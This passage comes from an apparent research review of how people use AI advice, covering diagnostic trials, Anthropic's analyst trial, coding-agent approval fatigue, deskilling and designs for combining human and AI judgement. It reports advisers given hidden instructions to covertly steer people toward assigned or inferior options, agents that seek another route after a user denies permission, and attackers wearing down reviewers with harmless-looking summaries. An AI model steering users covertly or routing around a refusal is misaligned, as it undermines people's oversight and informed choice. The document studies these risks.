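| Kidney cases (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Rare diseases (RareLens) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The doctors did better with AI in every row, and the AI alone did better still. The tasks and scoring differ too much for the size of the gaps to show a trend. In a second GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about treatment and care, physicians scored higher with the model but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

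Participants in the kidney trial missed much of the possible benefit of AI advice because they often kept a wrong answer when GPT-5's was right. They corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 such cases (48%). In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians likewise corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. Bad advice was a much smaller problem in the kidney trial, where only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

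The participants could not have caught up with GPT-5 just by resisting its bad advice better. They rejected 93 correct suggestions and had only 69 right answers to begin with, so they would have finished behind even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69 of those cases and they had kept all of those answers.

The participants who were going to receive AI suggestions also did worse before they saw them, getting 25.4% of cases right, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they expected to revise, although the trial wasn't designed to test this. If so, people who are asked for their own judgement before seeing the AI's may not give their best one.

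The earlier formula shows why a better AI can help people and still leave them further behind it. Suppose the AI in the example improves from 800 correct answers to 900. The doctor still gets 700 right alone, but now both are right on 660 questions, only the AI on 240 and only the doctor on 40. If she follows advice as before, her score with advice rises from 770 to 808, but the gap between her and the AI grows from 30 to 92. To beat the new AI, she would have to accept more than 88% of its correct advice, compared with 65% for the old AI, while still rejecting 70% of its wrong advice.

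Doctors still know things that the models miss. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American physicians real questions that other doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those with conventional resources, but still scored below the leading models alone. They typically had fewer than two exchanges with the model and often left out its valuable recommendations. The researchers calculated that adding those recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the model achieved.

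Training might help physicians make more use of AI advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. That is one of the largest gains in these trials, but all the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the training.

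Nearly all of these trials used written cases, which favour the AI. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, so the model doesn't have to notice that a patient is confused or ask about a symptom nobody has mentioned. A model that outperforms doctors on such cases might not outperform them in a clinic.

Trials with real patients have shown clear benefits on narrower tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when an AI marked possible growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without the AI. Neither trial tested the AI alone, so both are evidence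 of augmentation but can't show whether there was synergy.

Sánchez suggests that advice works better in these tasks because it is easy to check. A doctor can look again at a marked spot in a few seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making it. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, doctors will gain least from an AI whose advice depends on patterns they can't see, even when the advice is right.

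## When does AI advice decide the matter in practice?

People who have the right to reject AI advice often let it settle the decision anyway. In an October 2026 experiment, professional analysts chose between pairs of reasonable methods. In 86% of cases, they picked the method their AI agent favoured, although a coin flip had determined which one that was. Users of coding agents approve many actions without reading them. People may also lose the skill they would need to disagree, but this is less certain because the main studies of doctors who use AI reached different results.

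In all these cases a person keeps formal authority but may lose effective authority. A high approval rate doesn't prove this has happened, because the person may be approving good advice. A better test is to change the advice at random and see whether the decisions change with it.

### How control can pass to the adviser

Suppose the hospital's program outlines a shadow in a lung and also picks the earlier images to display, lists the options and drafts the report for the radiologist to sign. It displays last year's X-ray, which is too blurred to settle anything, but leaves out a clear one from four years ago that shows the shadow at the same size. It offers a CT scan in two or six weeks, but not the option of no scan. Then it writes a paragraph of reasons for a scan.

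Every statement in the draft may be true, and the radiologist is free to reject it. But she can agree with one click, while to reach a different decision she would have to search the archive for the missing image, think of the missing option and write her own reasons.

She may not have time to check every image properly. If a proper check takes three minutes and she has six hours, she can check 120 images. If the hospital sends her 360 because it now has the program, she has one minute for each. She could check 120 properly and sign the other 240 unread, or glance at all 360. Either way, the program settles most of the cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

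### A randomised trial with professional analysts

Experts usually assume that they still make the important choices when an AI agent writes code and runs calculations for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption for the AI company Anthropic. Their 50 participants were professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

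Some of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or stop it, and would extend it if productivity rose by at least about 3–4%. The board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to define it and settle three other questions before they could estimate anything.

| Question | One option | The other option |
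|---|---|---|
| What is productivity? | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| What is the comparison? | Changes over time on enrolled and other farms | Levels on enrolled and other farms, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms count? | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How much does each farm count? | All farms equally | Larger producers more |

Both options were defensible in every row, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). The choices could therefore easily move the estimate across the board's threshold.

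For each analyst and each question, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Another coin flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

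The analysts' choices matched the agent's 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If the four choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would have chosen the agent's favoured option all four times. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI made a reliable difference.

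The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its effects on that recommendation and on how often analysts recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate were between 17 and 23 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. But the coin flips for the earlier choices also affected the recommendation indirectly. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service from those flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst who accepts the agent's measure and method gets the estimate that follows from them, and the board's threshold then determines which recommendation that estimate supports.

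KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the AI agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

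The researchers then asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Someone who is asked why she chose a measure may, without hiding anything, give the best argument for it and not think about where she heard it. Experts have also failed to acknowledge influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations, but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence that a person reached a decision independently.

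The trial had only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of them had two years' experience or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The most important limit is that they had told the agent to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one. An ordinary agent might present both sides, but it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

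The trial also suggests what analysts would lose by working alone. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose not to use AI. Six of their analyses (55%) contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The group was small, and because its members selected themselves, they may have been less skilled or less careful to begin with. Even so, an organisation that bans agents to protect its analysts' independence should expect more mistakes.

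### Deference when there is no wrong answer

Researchers can measure overreliance only against a ground truth, and the choices in Anthropic's trial had none. Both options were defensible, so by the usual measures nobody who followed the agent made an error, just as a new employee doesn't make an error by adopting a colleague's definition of productivity. If two methods are equally good, it makes sense to accept the first one suggested and spend the time checking the code instead.

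Two defensible options can serve different purposes. Yield per hectare matters most to a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per dollar to one that is short of money. Someone who knew the cooperative's situation should have made that choice, but in most cases a coin flip decided it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can look sound while resting on judgement calls that its author barely considered. As KIberblick points out, an ordinary review won't help much, because a reviewer looking for errors will find none.

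Deference also causes a problem that appears only when many people use the same model. Suppose ten teams analyse the same data, and each is normally equally likely to choose either of two measures. The chance that at least nine of them choose the same one is about 2%. If all ten use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86% of the time, the chance is about 58%. A reader who sees nine teams agree may take this as strong support for the measure, even though most of the agreement comes from a single model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research.

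Finally, deferring to an AI adviser is safe only if its aims are compatible with the user's interests. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. People who can't tell a biased adviser from a neutral one won't know when to stop deferring.

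### Approving an agent's actions

The analysts faced five decisions in about an hour, but someone supervising a coding agent may face hundreds of requests in a session for permission to edit a file or run a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user has to pursue her own goal, judge each step and keep track of the agent's plan, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. Experienced developers cope with rules of thumb. They may treat the agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

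Interviews and user reports support Mitchell and colleagues' basic claim, although their own argument draws on other people's studies and part of their evidence is self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users of agents that work with files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts.

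Reading a prompt doesn't always help, and in 31 of the reports the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Refusing can also be ineffective because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, developers design agents to look for another route when a user denies permission. That is useful if the user objected to one particular command, but not if she objected to the agent's goal.

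Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Users who do this move the agent from an advisory role to a directive one, because its actions take effect unless they step in.

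More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions' experience. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring its work as a whole instead of approving each action. This is plausible, because someone who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it. But the figures don't measure how closely users watched the turns they left alone, or how many bad actions they missed. The reasons for interrupting also varied. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

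Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic had its own model classify these actions and could not see any later review, so the true shares may be higher. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, and for the rest, a user who approves too readily may be able to undo the damage.

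Approval fatigue is also a security problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability. The paper adds that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Signing off in seconds

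Human approval can become nominal even when the software is simple. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated Cigna, a large American health insurer, for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. They reported that its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether Cigna accepted the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

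At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would take 25,000 hours. A few files may have been reviewed carefully, but the average is too low for there to have been many. The doctors had the formal authority to pay any of these claims, but a matching rule determined nearly all the decisions.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. A patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. The company has also said that the software only matches codes and does not use AI. If so, the case is evidence about hurried approval rather than AI, but a more capable program would give the doctors even less reason to open the files.

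### Does the skill to disagree fade?

Even a person with plenty of time has to recognise a bad answer in order to reject it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same agent on the same hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result.

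Automation may weaken the expertise that this kind of checking requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly about operators in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Operators then rarely practise the work, yet they must take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill.

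The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. Some took place before the doctors' clinics began using AI and the rest afterwards, when the doctors were using it for other patients. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

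Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, because a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the cause. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. Another plausible explanation is that doctors got used to waiting for the AI's marks. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on.

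Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
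| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured unaided skill at different times. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

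The Norwegian result also does not rule out a decline in skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Budzyń's study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group was still learning throughout the study, so ordinary improvement could have masked a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, which found no decline in detection without AI.

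So far there is one finding of a substantial loss and no good evidence that it lasts. Even a temporary loss would be serious for a doctor who is supposed to correct an AI, because it would occur while she is using the system and needs to notice what it has missed. Budzyń's study measured doctors during that period, so it is the more relevant of the two despite its weaker design. Neither study tested how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes.

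## Which ways of combining AI and human judgement work?

Keeping human and AI judgements separate seems to produce more accurate decisions than asking people to evaluate AI advice. Dividing cases between people and AI can also work if each is better at some of them. Asking people to decide before they see the advice has had mixed results, and explanations tend to make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. However, the evidence for the more successful designs comes mostly from reanalysed data, a game, and theory rather than workplace trials.

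People who receive advice from a more accurate AI usually do worse than the AI alone because they can't reliably tell when to follow its advice. Some designs try to improve that judgement, and others make it unnecessary.

| Design | What the person has to do |
|---|---|
| Judging first | Form an opinion, then decide whether the AI's answer is a good reason to change it |
| Explanations and confidence ratings | Use the extra information to work out whether the advice is right |
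| AI as analyser or critic | Weigh evidence or objections without a recommendation |
| Independent tiebreak | Judge the case without seeing the AI's answer |
| Deferral | Decide the cases that the AI passes on |
| Narrowed choices | Choose among the options that the AI permits |

### Judging first

If the radiologist has to record her own opinion of an X-ray before seeing the program's answer, she looks at the whole image without knowing where the program found a shadow. She can then compare her opinion with the program's.

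Early support for this idea came from an experiment with 199 online participants, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three "cognitive forcing" designs were meant to make people think before accepting it.

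When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate explanations, 27% with a forcing design and 49% with no AI. Forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from wrong advice. But scores across all the questions were almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations, which implies that people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%).

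The researchers analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment can't show that judging first was what helped. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't.

A more recent trial tested whether it helps people to judge first when the AI is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but in the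 trial it correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

The physicians' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not prevent this. In the last block, physicians who had judged first scored 52.1% and the others 64.6%, but individual scores varied so much that this gap could be due to chance. The unaided first answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, so the physicians who gave them were giving up correct answers when the AI disagreed.

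The physicians' confidence in their own first answers also fell, faster than their trust in the AI. They may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong, which would have been reasonable if the AI had really been 96% accurate. Only 12.5% of the physicians reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue. A physician who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its yes-or-no answers.

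The decline was much faster than most real faults would cause, and the physicians had no patient to examine. A slower decline might be even harder to notice.

Whether the person or the AI goes first matters less when the AI works well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a customised version of GPT-4. Some read its analysis of a case before giving their own, and others read it afterwards. The system could then list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Overall, physicians scored about three points higher when they read the AI's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. But they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient.

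When physicians judged first, their answers also influenced the AI. The physicians pasted their answers into the system, and its analysis often repeated them, even though it had instructions to disregard them. In the 58 cases checked, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A developer could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

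Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first might still help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, but they didn't test this.

### Explanations and confidence ratings

Another approach is to give people more information to check the advice with. If the program explains that it flagged a shadow because of its irregular edge, the radiologist can look at the edge. This helps her reject wrong advice only if explanations for wrong answers look worse than explanations for right ones.

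Combinations of AI and human judgement often don't work. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. According to the same paper, explanations make people follow advice more often but don't help them tell right advice from wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that checking every explanation takes too much effort, so people treat having an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent.

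The format of an explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The last column of the table covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
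|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps radiologists identify the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis.

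Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The format made no significant difference in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this comparison left out the cases where a difference was most likely. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but the lists of five had the opposite effect, and the radiologists usually accepted the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

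*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that no single kind of support was best for every task. Written explanations from a language model worked best for logic problems stated in words. This may be because readers can check each step of a logical argument without outside knowledge.

A confidence rating is quicker to read than an explanation. It is useful if calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 60% of the cases where it reports 60% confidence. Many ratings are poorly calibrated. The ECG program, for example, greatly overestimated patients' risk of aortic stenosis. People may also respond poorly to well-calibrated ratings. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a warning when the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise describes mixed evidence, in which high confidence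 can increase trust but explanations sometimes fail to help people judge when to trust an AI.

The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had a better result with ratings from other AI models. Its 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in its recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. These ratings, averaged from three language models of different families, showed physicians which recommendations most needed checking.

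The gain of 7.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect. Mistakes that a model makes on its own may occur in cases that other models also find difficult, and those models' ratings could then be wrongly reassuring.

### AI that highlights, analyses or objects

An AI can also help without recommending anything. Guo and Spiess (2026) propose in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that it pick out the few facts in a file that matter most for the case. For example, it might show a hiring manager five lines of a long application. The AI can't invent a highlighted fact, as it could in a written summary, and the manager can combine the highlighted facts with what she learned in the interview. The selection can still mislead her if it leaves out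 something important.

Guo and Spiess tested the idea in a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten characteristics to show for each home reduced the simulated reader's losses by more than half, compared with showing the same ones for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 characteristics, because a true fact can make an estimate worse if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

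The best selection of facts depends on how people interpret it. A sophisticated reader considers why the AI chose these facts and learns something from what it left out, while a naive reader takes the facts at face value. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. They recommend designing for naive readers, which also makes the selection much easier to compute. The simulation had no human participants, so it's still unclear which kind of reader real managers are more like.

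Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, did test alternative roles on people. Their 140 participants sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task on which people were about 80% accurate alone. Everyone answered first and then got help from an AI in one of three roles:

- The recommender named a category and highlighted words for and against it.
- The analyser showed evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely.
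- The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the participant's answer, even when the AI agreed with that answer.

Participants did best with the recommender when the AI was 90% accurate. When it was 65% accurate, they tended to do best with the analyser, although its lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. If an AI is less accurate than the person using it, its recommendation is often a bad reason for her to change her mind, but its evidence may still draw her attention to something she missed.

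The devil's advocate made participants less likely to end up with a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, but more likely when the AI was right. Because it objected to every answer, participants could not tell from an objection whether they had made a mistake.

Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could make a recommendation when it is confident and offer only analysis when it isn't. They didn't test such a system, and the groups in their experiment were small.

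### Independent judgements with a tiebreak

All the designs so far leave the person to decide how much weight the AI's view deserves. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method that avoids this. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides the case.

A person and an AI can each answer a yes-or-no question independently, with a second person answering independently only if the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of all three and saves much of the second person's time. The AI can't determine the answer alone, because at least one person has always chosen the final answer independently.

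Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths during colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers took judgements that people had made without AI, paired them in every possible way and worked out the decision each tiebreak would have produced. They then compared the accuracy of these decisions with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

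The tiebreak was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The second person had to settle 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The formula for advice shows where the gain comes from. On average across the datasets, the first person and the AI were both right in about 56% of cases (b). Only the AI was right in 21% (d1), and only the first person in 13% (d2). Working alone, the AI was therefore right in 77% of cases and the first person in 69%.

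People who received advice followed it in 34% of the cases where only the AI was right, and rejected it in 80% of the cases where only they were right. Their accuracy was

56 + 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13 ≈ 73.5%

A second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it in 71% of the cases where it was right and the first person wrong. In the opposite cases, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. The tiebreak's accuracy was

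56 + 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 ≈ 77%

(These rounded averages give a gain of 3.5 points, somewhat below the researchers' estimate from the full data.)

A second person who settled disagreements between the AI and the first person was worse at catching the AI's errors than someone given its advice, but accepted its correct answers twice as often. That mattered more because the AI was usually right in these disagreements. People given advice mostly kept their first answer, whereas the second person had no earlier answer to defend.

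On these averages, the tiebreak is only as accurate as the AI alone. The tiebreak would be right about 81% of the time if everyone's errors were independent, but difficult cases tend to mislead both people and AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person made the AI's mistake more than half the time. An organisation might still use the tiebreak if it wants a person behind every decision.

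The method fails when the second person has little ability at the task. In one dataset, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right only 51.1% of the time, so a tiebreak was almost random. The AI was 87% accurate, and people would have done better to follow it more often. Berger and colleagues also compared the tiebreak with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations or similar help. The tiebreak was better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three, and all three of the worse results came from the hotel reviews.

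When the AI was wrong, the tiebreak was about 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people without AI. A hospital whose program broke down like the one in the heart-sound trial could therefore do worse with a tiebreak than with no AI.

Choosing a good second person makes a large difference to accuracy. When the first person was in the least accurate third, having someone from the most accurate third break ties was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. A hospital could have junior doctors read every scan and its best specialists read only those where the junior doctor and the AI disagree.

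Nobody has yet shown that these gains occur in a workplace. The people in the datasets didn't know that their judgements would be used in a tiebreak. A doctor who expects a colleague to settle disputes might take less care, as participants in the kidney trial may have done when they expected to see AI suggestions. The colleague would also know that every case she received was disputed, which could change how she reads them.

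### Dividing the cases

A person and an AI can also work on different cases. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, so it is directive for the cases it keeps. Screening programmes that sort scans by AI score use a version of deferral.

Suppose the hospital's program reports a confidence level for each of 1,000 X-rays, and the hospital has measured how accurate the program and the radiologist are at each level.

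| Program's confidence | X-rays | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 98% | 92% |
| Medium | 300 | 90% | 88% |
| Low | 200 | 65% | 80% |

The program alone gets 890 X-rays right and the radiologist alone gets 884. If the program keeps the first two groups and passes the third to the radiologist, together they get 490 + 270 + 160 = 920 right. This is synergy, and the radiologist reads only a fifth of the images.

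To choose the threshold, the hospital also has to consider the cost of her time. It should pass on a case if

(h − c) × L > r

where h is the probability that the radiologist is right, c is the program's confidence, L is the cost of an error and r is the cost of her reading the image. Suppose an error costs $1,000 on average, a reading costs $50, and she is right about 80% of the difficult images. The program should then pass on any image for which its confidence is below 75%. At 78% she would still be slightly more accurate, but the improvement would be worth only $20. If a missed cancer costs much more than a false alarm, the hospital needs a separate threshold for each kind of error.

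Deferral fails if the program is badly calibrated, because it then keeps cases it should pass on. It also fails if the program's difficult cases are even harder for people. If the radiologist were right about only 60% of the low-confidence images, the combination would get 880 right, fewer than the program alone. The hospital therefore has to measure her accuracy on the images she would receive, rather than rely on her overall average of 88%.

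Guo and Spiess cite a 2026 paper by Tan and colleagues that derives a rule for when to call in a human reviewer if reviewers' time is limited, and applies it to AI-assisted peer review.

Sometimes the person decides which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can give a decision to an AI without reviewing the result. She can't tell some cases apart, so she groups cases into categories and hands over a category if she expects the AI to do better on it than she would. For example, a driver might let the car drive itself on all quiet roads, including one with a hidden driveway that she doesn't know about.

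In this model, the AI that is most accurate overall isn't necessarily the best one to hand cases to. Suppose people use an AI agent to book holidays but never business trips, because it doesn't know their employers' rules. Its developer should make it better at booking holidays, even if it becomes worse at business trips. That could change what people use it for, so the developer would have to adjust it again. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although repeated adjustment often came close to the best design in simulations.

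The model assumes that people know how well the AI performs in each category. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did better when people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. An organisation that lets staff choose what to delegate should therefore give them the AI's results for each type of case, not just one overall figure.

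### Narrowing the choices

An AI can also rule out the options it rates as poor and let a person choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a firefighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player put out one burning square, while the fire could spread from the others.

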